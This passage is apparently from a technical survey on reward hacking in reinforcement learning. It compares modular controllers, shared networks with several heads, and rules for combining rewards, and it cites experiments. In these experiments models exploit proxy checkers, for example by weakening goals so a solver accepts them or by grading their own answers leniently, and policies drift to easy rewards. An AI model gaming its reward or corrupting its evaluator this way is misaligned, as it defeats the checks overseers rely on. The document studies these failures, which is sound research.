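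Simpkins and Isbell demonstrated the effect with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a small grid. They trained one module for each goal with Sarsa and added up the modules' action values. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module, the agent settled at a significantly lower score.

A cleverer arbiter can't remove the difficulty altogether. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas showed in 2006 that choosing an action from modules' preferences is a form of social choice, the problem of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Arrow's impossibility theorem therefore applies. As Simpkins and Isbell set out the result, a designer would like an arbiter to have five properties:

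- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers an action, the arbiter selects that action.
- A module's preference between two actions does not depend on whether some other action is available.
- Multiplying one module's values by a positive constant does not change the arbiter's choice.
- No module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no arbiter meets all five requirements. Adding up action values violates only the requirement about multiplication, so the designer has to put all the rewards on a common scale in advance. A designer who can do that can also write the single summed reward.

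Simpkins and Isbell responded by giving up the last property. In their method, Arbi-Q, the arbiter is a reinforcement learner with its own reward, and it learns which module should choose the action in each state. Because it never compares the modules' values, multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 did no harm. But the arbiter's reward is a single number for the whole agent, so the original problem returns if the designer gets that number wrong. In the experiment, Simpkins and Isbell used the same score to reward the arbiter and to measure success. The result therefore shows that a correct overall reward can compensate for badly scaled modules, but it doesn't show what happens when the overall reward is a flawed proxy.

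An arbiter that picks one module also loses information that summing the modules' values would preserve. In the earlier example, local Q-learning gives both modules a value of 10 for "middle" and 6 for "safe". Both propose "middle", so an arbiter that can only pick a module cannot choose "safe", however good the arbiter's own reward is. Russell and Zimdars likewise considered it an advantage that their subagents report values instead of recommending actions.

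Training a single policy still requires someone to compare objectives, such as deciding how much dust is worth a broken vase, but that decision appears in one formula, where a designer can inspect it. Defenders of modular controllers can fairly reply that the impossibility result matters most when different people wrote the modules separately, and that one team can agree on a common scale.

### Objectives that no module represents

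Everything so far assumes that the designer has listed the right objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when the list is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. Every attribute has a minimum, more of any attribute is better, and limited resources prevent them all from rising together.

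Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a content recommender that affects four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table adds invented starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

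| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, since revenue and engagement start from a low level. Later the proxy keeps rising while the true utility falls below its starting point. Giving revenue and engagement separate heads would not prevent this, because neither head measures diversity or well-being. A monitor would also detect no disagreement between the heads.

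A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one common reason these conditions hold, since each further unit of revenue adds less utility and requires giving up more of something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the result holds whatever optimisation algorithm the robot uses, so it also covers modular controllers, as long as they eventually maximise the proxy. A modular agent stuck in an attractor might avoid the harm, but only because it would also fail to do its task.

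The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose give the modular side a better reply. One is to let the robot change only the attributes in its proxy and hold the others constant. This resembles confining a module's actions, although it requires the robot to preserve things that nobody has listed. The other is to update the proxy regularly. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough, a person can guarantee steady improvement by choosing, at each update, the attributes whose increase would add the most utility for the resources used. Separate value heads could make these updates quicker, but neither remedy requires them.

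A reward that includes every attribute people care about can still fail if it gets the trade-offs wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every such attribute but weigh the attributes differently than people do. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind drives the world towards that state, however little people value it. In their example, a restaurant agent is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

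How much harm a wrong weight does depends on the available trade-offs. Suppose people value two attributes as 2a + b, while the proxy is a + 2b. If a and b must add up to at most 1, the proxy's optimum is a = 0, b = 1, which people value at 1 when they could have had 2. If the squares of a and b must add up to at most 1, both optima include some of each attribute, and the loss is only 20 per cent. The theorem shows that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce one. Even with a head for every objective, the weights still have to be chosen, and an error in them does the same damage in either design.

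### Whether one reward can be enough

The most ambitious argument for a single reward is *Reward is enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social behaviour. If they are right, a designer does not need a separate module and objective for each ability. But this would not protect against a misspecified reward, because an agent that acquired these abilities by maximising the wrong reward would use them to maximise it further.

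Cross and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that reward maximisation can fully describe human preferences, and note that Skalse and Abate (2023) and Pitis (2023) challenge this under specific formalisations. A single reward cannot capture some preferences. Suppose a robot can clean only one of two flats, and its owner wants to maximise the smaller of the two tenants' expected benefits. Always choosing the same flat gives one tenant a benefit of 1 and the other 0, so the smaller is 0. Tossing a coin gives each tenant an expected benefit of 0.5, so the owner prefers it to either fixed choice. No single reward can rank the coin toss above both fixed choices, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

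This nonlinear exception to the equivalence is a reason to estimate each tenant's benefit separately, but not to train separate policies. A single policy could learn to toss the coin if it were trained to maximize the smaller of the two estimated returns.

### A safeguard that needs no modules

A designer who can't correct the reward can still control how the agent learns from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do this for an agent with a single policy. Their method, MCVL, applies to agents that store their experiences in a memory and learn from samples of it. An experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL first trains the agent on a set of experiences that contain no exploits, and then screens new ones as follows:

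1. Copy the agent twice. Train one copy for a fixed number of updates on the existing memory, and the other for the same number on the memory plus the new experience.
2. Let both copies act for n steps from the same starting states. Score each with the agent's current reward model R̂, which predicts rewards, and its current value function:

   G = R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

3. Store the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy. Otherwise discard it and restart the episode.

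To save time, the agent runs this check only when the reward it receives differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set threshold.

The Rocks and Diamonds test environment shows how the screening works. Diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, but a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. The agent first learns in a version without the switch. When it later receives 10 for a rock, the copy that learns from this experience starts to collect rocks. The current reward model still scores rocks at −1, so that copy loses the comparison and the agent discards the experience.

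Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each. In one control task, a robot arm could earn a one-time bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. The ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. In all seven tasks, agents using MCVL performed comparably on the true reward to agents trained on it. In the control tasks, a policy that stopped learning after the initial training did substantially worse than MCVL, so the method was not simply freezing the agent. In a variant of one grid world where the bonus did not conflict with the goal, MCVL accepted every experience and learned the best policy.

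In further tests, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner when it had no initial training on clean data. In the one environment where the researchers varied the amount of this training, 300 steps were enough for every run. Comparing policies after a single update was unreliable because the critic and the reward model already favoured the exploit by the time the policy changed. When the researchers removed the screening and trained the agent on a frozen copy of the initial reward model, it still matched the agent with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the reward model on clean data. The screening mattered most where that model contained errors.

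Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the score G is always within ε of the true return, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. This condition is demanding because it compares the agent's estimates with the true objective. A reward model that has learned to give the dust robot 40 points for spilling is wrong by 40 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the bound on ε then approaches 400 over a long run, four times the value of honest cleaning, so the guarantee is too weak to rule out spilling.

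Whether MCVL would stop the dust robot therefore depends on how its reward model generalises. If the model has learned only that normal cleaning earns about 10 and gives spilling a lower score, MCVL rejects the first spill. If it has learned that reward rises with the amount of dust collected, it predicts 40 for spilling, and MCVL does not reject the spill. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit using CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model already assigns reward to collecting boosts, MCVL accepts the exploit.

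The method also needs to predict what each copy will do, and most of the experiments used the environment's true dynamics to do so. In a tomato-watering task, where standing at a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only with a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

In MCVL, one part of the agent learns while another decides what it may learn from, so advocates of modular controllers could call it modular. But both parts learn from the same observed reward, and one policy chooses every action, so the protection doesn't come from dividing up the objectives. A designer could also screen each module of a modular controller in the same way. The screening made training on the control tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, and Opryshko and colleagues did not compare MCVL with a modular agent given the same extra computation.

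## The case for a shared network with several heads

A controller can combine features of separate modules and a single policy by putting most of its parameters in a shared trunk and adding a small head for each objective or role. This keeps the separate rewards and diagnostics of a modular controller while using little more compute than one network. Supporters also argue that sharing a trunk limits proxy-reward capture, because a change to the trunk that exploits one objective should disturb the others, which leaves training fewer ways to exploit any of them.

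### One language model in three roles

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate planning tasks from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A separate program, the solver, then searches for a plan. The solver's acceptance is only a proxy reward, because the solver checks the formal version, not the English one. If the task is to stack three blocks but the model writes a goal that mentions only two, the solver finds a plan for the easier problem and accepts it.

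The model, Qwen2.5-7B, has about seven billion parameters and plays three roles. The Actor writes the formal version, and the Judge predicts whether the solver will accept it. If the solver rejects it, the Editor makes up to five repairs, guided by the solver's error messages. The roles share about 95% of the parameters, and each has a head with about 1.67%. Each role also has its own training signal:

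- The Actor's reward is b₀ + 0.3s, where b₀ is 1 if the solver accepts the first version and 0 if it does not, and s is the Judge's score between 0 and 1.
- The Editor's reward is b_T − 0.1T, where T is the number of repairs and b_T is the solver's verdict on the final version.
- The Judge learns to predict the solver's verdict on the first version, with an extra penalty for scores on the wrong side of 0.5.

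Zhang and colleagues give a reason not to train the Actor and the Editor on the final verdict alone. Suppose the Editor can repair any draft in exactly two steps. The final reward is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 whatever the Actor wrote, so it doesn't favour faithful drafts over unfaithful ones. The Actor's own reward favours drafts that the solver accepts at once, but this favours faithful drafts only to the extent that the solver accepts them more often than unfaithful ones.

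### Counting the directions open to an exploit

The argument for sharing parameters takes the form of a theorem about small changes to the model. Let J(θ) be the Actor's expected reward when the model has parameters θ, and let C(θ) be the probability that its output is correct for the task as stated in English. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the reward rises with each parameter. Zhang and colleagues define the reward-hacking gradient as

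g = ∇J − a∇C,

where a is a positive constant that converts correctness into units of reward. It is the part of the slope in reward that a gain in correctness does not explain. A small change Δθ then produces an unexplained gain of about g · Δθ.

The worst case is the largest such gain from any allowed change of length 1 or less. The change that produces it points along the projection of g onto the allowed directions, and the gain equals the length of that projection. The theorem assumes that the coordinates of g are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With d allowed directions, the projection's squared length is a sum of d terms that each average σ², so its length is about σ√d. The comparison between designs then depends only on d.

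If each role has its own model, the Actor can change any of its P parameters without affecting the Judge or the Editor, and the worst-case gain grows as σ√P. For the shared design, the theorem allows only changes that don't affect the other two roles. This rules out changes to their heads and changes along any direction in the trunk where the Judge's or the Editor's training gradients are ever nonzero. Zhang and colleagues assume that these gradients span the whole trunk, so the Actor can change only the h parameters in its own head, and the gain is at most about σ√h.

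A head with 1.67% of seven billion parameters has about 117 million. The ratio between the two gains is √(P/h) = √(1/0.0167), or about 7.7. The result for separate models depends only on the Actor's size, so a monolithic policy with seven billion parameters would be just as exposed as a separate Actor of the same size.

### What the theorem leaves out

Training does not impose the restriction that produces this factor. It minimises a weighted sum of the three roles' losses, so it can make a change that harms the Judge slightly if the Actor gains enough. An exploit may also leave the other roles no worse off. Suppose an honest draft needs two repairs, while a draft with a weakened goal passes immediately. The Editor earns 0.8 for the honest draft and 1 for the weakened one, and the Judge can predict both verdicts correctly. The theorem excludes this exploit from the shared design because it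 affects all three roles, but none of their training signals discourages it.

If the Actor could change only its head, it would have fewer ways to exploit the solver, but also fewer ways to become more correct. A designer could get the same σ√h without a Judge or an Editor by freezing the trunk of a single policy and training only a small head. To that extent, the theorem is about how many parameters can change, and the roles matter only as a reason for keeping some of them fixed.

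Even under the analysis's own assumptions, the factor of 7.7 depends heavily on how much of the trunk the Judge and Editor constrain. Zhang and colleagues note that if they leave k directions in the trunk unconstrained, the gain grows as σ√(h + k). If they leave a tenth of the trunk unconstrained, the factor falls to about 3. The main training run used roughly 12,000 solver interactions. If each supplied one gradient for the Judge or the Editor, those gradients could span at most 12,000 of the trunk's more than six billion directions, and the factor would be about 1.02. The full distribution of possible tasks and outputs could cover far more directions, but a training run uses only the tasks and outputs sampled during it.

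The assumption that g is equally strong in every direction is also doubtful. Dropping a condition from a goal is a specific behaviour that may depend on only a few parameters. Sharing the trunk gives no protection if those parameters all lie in the Actor's head, and much more than a factor of 7.7 if they all lie in well-covered parts of the trunk. The analysis also covers only one small step from a fixed starting point, which isn't enough to predict where thousands of steps will lead.

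The most serious difficulty is that the Judge learns from the same solver as the Actor. A Judge that predicted the solver perfectly would score everything the solver accepts as 1 and everything else as 0. The Actor's reward would then be b₀ + 0.3b₀ = 1.3b₀, which ranks outputs exactly as the solver does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the Judge's average distance from true correctness is at most ε + δ, where δ is its error in predicting the solver and ε is the share of outputs on which the solver and true correctness disagree. But capture increases ε. They argue that ε is small because off-the-shelf models such as GPT-4o show gaps below 10 percentage points, but in their own experiments, training on the solver's verdict alone produced a gap of 14.2 points.

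### What happened to the plans

Unlike most experiments on modular agents, this one measured the true objective separately from the proxy. After training, Zhang and colleagues used a reference checker, which they had never used for training, to compare each accepted output with the original task's goal, objects and rules of action. The table gives averages over four planning domains from the PlanBench benchmark.

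| System | Solver accepts | Accepted and faithful | Unfaithful share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to translate | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to translate and repair | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Trained on the solver's verdict only | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Three-role system without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full three-role system | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

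Training on the solver's verdict alone appears to have caused proxy-reward capture. The solver accepted more outputs from the trained model than from the prompted translator, but fewer were faithful. The comparison is rough because the prompted translator had worked examples and up to six attempts. The kinds of error also suggest proxy-reward capture. After solver-only training, weakened goals made up 38.4% of unfaithful outputs, or about 14% of all accepted outputs. In the full system, they made up about 1% of accepted outputs, and most of the remaining errors were subtler mistakes in the rules of action or omitted constraints.

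The full system therefore resisted this misspecified reward much better. But the Actor and the Editor also shared a trunk in the version without the Judge, and its unfaithful share was only 2.4 points lower than with solver-only training. Nearly all the improvement came with the Judge. The Judge could have helped by adding its score to the Actor's reward or by shaping the shared layers through its own training. Zhang and colleagues did not test these separately. Giving the Judge its own network while keeping its scores the same would show whether sharing the trunk matters.

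Some evidence supports the effect on the reward. Across 3,110 candidate outputs, the Judge's average score was 0.76 for accepted and faithful outputs, 0.48 for accepted but unfaithful ones and 0.19 for those the solver rejected. At these averages, the Actor earns 1.23 for a faithful output and 1.14 for an unfaithful one. This small difference favours faithfulness, but it is an error by the Judge's training target, which is 1 for any output the solver accepts. Perhaps unfaithful outputs resemble rejected ones, and the Judge has not fully learned to distinguish them. If so, longer training could make the Judge more accurate but less useful as protection, because the difference would shrink.

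Zhang and colleagues also trained three separate 7B models, one for each role, and tested them on Mystery BlocksWorld, a domain that hides the usual names of objects and actions. The shared model solved 71% of these tasks and the separate models solved none. The paper presents this as consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the separate models exploited the solver. A system that had learned to do so would have a high acceptance rate but few faithful plans. The separate models had no plans accepted, so they failed to learn the task, and there is no way to calculate what share of their accepted plans were unfaithful. The comparison also doesn't control for size, since the separate models had three times as many parameters in total.

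Neither an Actor alone nor an Actor with an Editor solved any of the Mystery BlocksWorld tasks, although the first used a single model and the second a shared trunk. The result for the Actor with an Editor conflicts with another in the same paper, where the system without the Judge produced accepted and faithful outputs for 13% of tasks in this domain. The paper does not explain the difference.

### When shared layers spread an exploit

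An experiment small enough for exact calculation better explains what sharing does. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The automatic checker accepted the correct answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of checker errors constant.

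Before training, an accepted answer had a 12.8% chance of being wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, but raised it to an average of 16.0% when the same wrong answer worked on every problem. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with separate parameters for each problem, the result hardly depended on whether the problems shared the same wrong answer.

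The mechanism is simple if the network gives the wrong answer equal probability on every problem and every update carries over equally to the others. Let V be the average reward and u the share of problems on which the checker accepts the wrong answer. Training compares each reward with the average, so the wrong answer gains 1 − V where the checker accepts it and loses V where the checker rejects it. The net pressure is proportional to

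u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

With V at 0.5, a wrong answer that earns reward on one problem in 64 has a net pressure of about −0.48, so sharing the network suppresses it. If the wrong answer earns reward on every problem, the net pressure is +0.5 and sharing spreads it.

The trend was more reliable than the direction of change. When the wrong answer worked everywhere, the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting point. With a larger learning rate, all ten rose, by an average of 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues also found that the simple share u is an imperfect measure, because some problems influence one another more than others and the network produces the wrong answer more often on some problems.

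Their experiment shares parameters across problems, not roles, but the same reasoning suggests that a shared trunk should help against an exploit if the other roles' training penalises it, and make the exploit worse if their training rewards it. In the planning system, the solver accepts a weakened goal whichever role's signal it supplies. In the dust robot, the battery and breakage heads predict the same values for spilling as for cleaning, so training them doesn't teach the shared layers to avoid spilling.

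Sharing can also let an agent corrupt its own evaluator. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used one language model both to answer instructions and to check the answers against a list of requirements. The reward was the share of requirements that the model marked as satisfied. With a fixed external checker, the model could raise this reward only by changing its answers, but with shared parameters it could also raise it by checking more leniently. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instructions that simple rules can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the decline to the model approving almost everything. This is also a severe case of role drift, because the model stopped working as a checker.

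The remedy was to keep training the checker on labelled examples and to penalise it for approving everything. Zhang and colleagues' planner has a similar safeguard, because the solver labels every draft, and a Judge that approved everything would be wrong about each one the solver rejected. But those labels can't correct a Judge that approves weakened goals.

A model can exploit its reward even when the labels are accurate. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to write solutions and grade them, and rewards its grades for matching the true results. According to the paper, the model can then earn reward by writing obviously wrong solutions, because these are easy to grade.

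### A shared trunk in the reward model

The best evidence that sharing itself can help comes from a different part of the system, the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model two heads. One learned which of two answers people preferred, and the other predicted separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate reward model for each job and combined their scores.

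The experiment used each reward model in two ways: to train a policy and to pick the best of up to 405 sampled answers. A larger reward model, trained on more preference data, provided a "gold" score that stood in for the true objective. When a policy was trained with a single-head reward model, the gold score rose and then fell while the reward model's own score kept rising, at least when the training and test prompts came from the same source. With the shared model, the gold score kept rising.

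The separate pair had about twice as many parameters as the shared model. It did well in policy training on unfamiliar prompts, but when it picked among sampled answers it did worse than the single-head model, because its weak quality ratings made the combined score worse. The shared model beat the pair in both uses. The shared model did about as well when the researchers used only its preference head, so the gain can't have come from combining two scores. Training on detailed ratings seems to have given the shared layers a better representation of quality, which the preference head could use.

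Only the reward model in these experiments had several heads; the policy was monolithic. The experiments therefore show that a shared trunk can produce a better proxy reward, but they do not show that an agent with several heads better resists a bad one. The gold score also came from a learned model, which may share some of the proxy's errors.

### One value head for each reward

Adding a value head takes few extra parameters. A critic's trunk turns each state into a list of numbers, x, and a simple head computes a weighted sum, Vᵢ = wᵢ · x + cᵢ. If x has 4,000 entries, each head adds 4,001 parameters, while a separate critic for each reward would need its own trunk. Each head learns from its own reward, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' critic, and the errors from all the heads train the trunk.

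*Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, applies this multi-head design to language models that learn from several rewards. It proves that the multi-head loss has a lower irreducible error, meaning error that better fitting cannot remove, than the usual single-head loss. In tests on multi-step search and mathematical reasoning, the design improved both the critic and the policy. Like most of the advantages reported for separate networks, these are advantages in learning from the given rewards.

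The number of value heads does not show how many objectives an agent has, because heads need not correspond to different rewards. *VETTA* (2026) starts from a pretrained language model, removes some of its layers to save computation, and adds two value heads. One estimates the return before each complete response, and the other estimates it before each token, the small unit of text that the model produces at each step.

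Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) come closer to testing resistance to capture in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They trained image generators that start from random noise and remove it in 40 or 50 steps. The models receive a reward only for the finished picture. The critic, a modified copy of the generator, predicts this reward from a partly finished picture. When there are several rewards, it has one head for each.

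Liang and colleagues saw clear shortcuts when they trained only on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers and colours. The objects were correct, but the backgrounds became simple or disappeared. Adding HPS, a learned model of which pictures people prefer, kept the objects correct and produced richer scenes. The extra reward delayed the shortcuts and made them less severe, but they could still dominate after enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. A penalty for moving away from the original generator slowed training, but models that reached the same reward had similar faults with or without it.

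This evidence consists of example pictures, with no separate measure of overall quality. It also compares one reward with several, so it can't show what the heads contributed. Another test varied the heads on the smaller of two generators, with three rewards: GenEval, HPS, and CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its description. The table also includes GRPO, which compares pictures made from the same prompt and needs no critic.

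| Training on all three rewards | CLIP | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value head per reward | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.499 |
| One value head for all rewards | 0.280 | 0.314 | 0.424 |
| GRPO, no critic | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.469 |

Separate heads scored higher than a single head on every reward, but these were the rewards used in training. The result shows that separate heads helped the model maximise its proxy rewards, but it doesn't show that they protected anything those proxies left out.

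The details of the training method support this reading. Liang and colleagues set the discount factor and a related parameter to 1, so the policy learned from the difference R − V(s), where R is the final reward and V(s) is the critic's prediction. Subtracting V(s) does not change the policy's expected update, because the prediction is the same whatever action the policy takes:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) V(s) = V(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0.

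A better critic makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, apart from small effects of clipping and rescaling. The heads could therefore help the policy reach high reward sooner, but could do almost nothing to prevent it from learning an exploit. The protection must have come from adding HPS, so a monolithic policy trained on the same summed reward would have the same protection.

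On the larger generator, the value heads may have made the problem worse. The policy with this better critic scored 0.924 on GenEval, the reward that had produced the shortcuts, against 0.771 for GRPO. But it scored only 0.313 on HPS, the reward that had counteracted them, against 0.339 for GRPO. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether its pictures also had poorer backgrounds.

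## How the rule for combining objectives decides which one wins

Liang and colleagues' image generators took fewer shortcuts once a second reward was added, and their separate value heads contributed almost nothing to the improvement. Having several objectives may itself offer some protection, but the cleaning robot has four and still empties its bin onto the floor, so we also need to examine how the objectives are combined.

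### Six rules applied to the cleaning robot

Take the robot with heads for dust, battery charge, breakage and noise, and let the faulty dust score have no upper limit. The literature often calls each separate reward a channel. A designer could merge the four channels in at least six ways:

- A sum adds the scores, perhaps with weights.
- Per-channel normalisation first rescales each score, by subtracting its mean over the options being compared and dividing by its standard deviation, and then adds.
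- A constraint maximises one score among the options whose other scores reach a set level.
- A minimum ranks each option by its worst score.
- A lexicographic order compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties.
- A gate counts the other scores only if one chosen objective is satisfied.

In the table, breakage has the special position in the constraint, the order and the gate.

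| Rule | Ordinary cleaning | Tipping out plant pots | Emptying the bin and re-collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Sum after normalising each score | 0.7 | −3.5 | 2.8 |
| Most dust, if breakage scores at least 0.5 | 0.5 | fails | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Breakage first, then dust | 0.9, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9, then 2.0 |
| Sum, if breakage scores at least 0.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.1 |

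Every rule except the plain sum protects the plant pots, but none stops the bin trick. Emptying the bin scores at least as high as cleaning on every objective, so any rule that never penalises a higher score must rank the bin trick at least as high as cleaning. At best, such a rule produces a tie. For example, if battery were the lowest score for both actions, at 0.4, the minimum rule would give each action 0.4 and the dust reward would not affect the choice.

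Under the constraint, the order and the gate, the outcome also depends on which objective is constrained, ranked first or used as the gate. If dust came first in the lexicographic order, both tricks would beat cleaning whatever the other scores were.

Random noise in a channel does the least harm when the controller sums the channels, because errors in both directions average out over many samples. Normalisation can make the noise much more harmful. The battery scores in this example differ by only 0.1 and the breakage scores by 0.8, but normalisation gives both the same influence, even if the battery difference is sensor noise.

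When the rule takes the minimum of the objectives, noise lowers the result on average. Suppose two objectives both have a true value of 0.5, but each reading is independently 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The lower reading is 0.3 three times out of four, so the minimum averages 0.4. Under a lexicographic order, later objectives count only when actions tie on the first, and any noise in the first breaks those ties, so designers usually need a threshold or a tolerance. Noise affects constraints and gates most near their thresholds, where one wrong reading can admit a harmful action or exclude a good one.

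### Why a sum can favour the easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which each reward channel is accurate but training on the merged reward still goes wrong. A language model answering a question can earn a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for brevity. In the paper's simplified model, it chooses among three actions, which might be called guessing, solving and doing nothing useful. Guessing favours the auxiliary reward and solving favours the primary one.

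Two numbers describe the task. The compatibility η is the probability that an answer earns both rewards at once. The primary success rate ρ is the probability that solving earns the correctness reward in the remaining cases. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| | Correct and brief | Brief only | Correct only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Solving | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

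Guessing is correct 10% of the time and always brief, so its expected sum is 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10. Solving is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, so its expected sum is 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01. If the designer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, guessing is worth 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.19, and solving is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.829.

The theorem extends this from sums to any symmetric rule, meaning one whose result stays the same if the two rewards trade places. Let f(1, 0) be the merged reward for an answer that is correct but not brief, and so on. Both actions earn f(1, 1) with probability η. In the other cases guessing is certain of one reward, while solving earns one only with probability ρ. The gap in expected reward is therefore

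(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)],

which for the sum is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that training drives the probability of guessing to 1 under these conditions:

- The rule is symmetric, never falls when a reward rises, and gives more for one reward than for none.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Training uses GRPO, with at least two answers to each prompt.
- The policy follows the average update exactly, without sampling noise.

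The starting probabilities don't affect which behavior eventually wins, as long as none is zero. In a run that began with 45% solving and 5% guessing, training at first made solving more common, but guessing then took over and reached 99% after 10,235 updates. Another run, with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, needed about a million updates, so a real training run might end long before it reaches the outcome the theorem predicts.

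Guessing is the best action for the summed reward, and training finds it. The error is in the exchange rate, because the sum weights brevity as highly as correctness and the designer does not. The proxy in Cross and colleagues' restaurant had the same kind of error, with the right attributes but the wrong weights. If the designer's weights are w_P for the primary reward and w_A for the auxiliary one, the takeover counts as reward hacking exactly when ρw_P > w_A. It would not count as reward hacking if the designer valued brevity and correctness equally.

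### Why a smaller weight may not help

Giving brevity less weight fixes the example, but it doesn't work for every prompt. With weights of 0.9 for solving and 0.1 for brevity, the training reward in the example equals the designer's own valuation, and solving wins easily. In this model, exact policy-gradient training selects solving whenever w_A/w_P is below ρ. But ρ varies from prompt to prompt, and on a problem that the policy solves only one time in ten, a ratio of 1 to 9 is already too high.

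GRPO adds a difficulty of its own. It computes each answer's advantage, the number that makes the answer more or less probable, as

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

over the group of answers to one prompt. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and two are brief. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the rewards are 0.1 twice and 0 six times, so the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. Each brief answer gets an advantage of 0.075/0.043, or about 1.7. With a weight of 1, every quantity is ten times as large and the advantage is again 1.7. The weight has no effect on any group without a correct answer, and hard problems produce many such groups. Li, Woo and colleagues calculated that when no answer can earn both rewards and ρ is 0.2 or less, guessing wins even with a weight ratio of 1 to 1,000 and a policy that starts with 85% solving.

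*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the same cancellation in agents that carry out household tasks in a text world. The agents earned a reward for completing the task and a small extra one for getting better at predicting their next observation. They learned to stay where everything was predictable, so prediction accuracy reached 100% while task success fell to about zero. Reducing the extra reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference. When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success rose to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of an agent without the extra reward.

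Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, although the agent never became stuck at zero. Under this kind of normalisation, a noisy channel can therefore seriously harm performance even when the agent has nothing to exploit in it.

### Gating on a trusted reward

Li, Woo and colleagues propose a rule called Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. It selects one channel as the anchor and gives credit for the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With correctness as the anchor, the reward is

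R = R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

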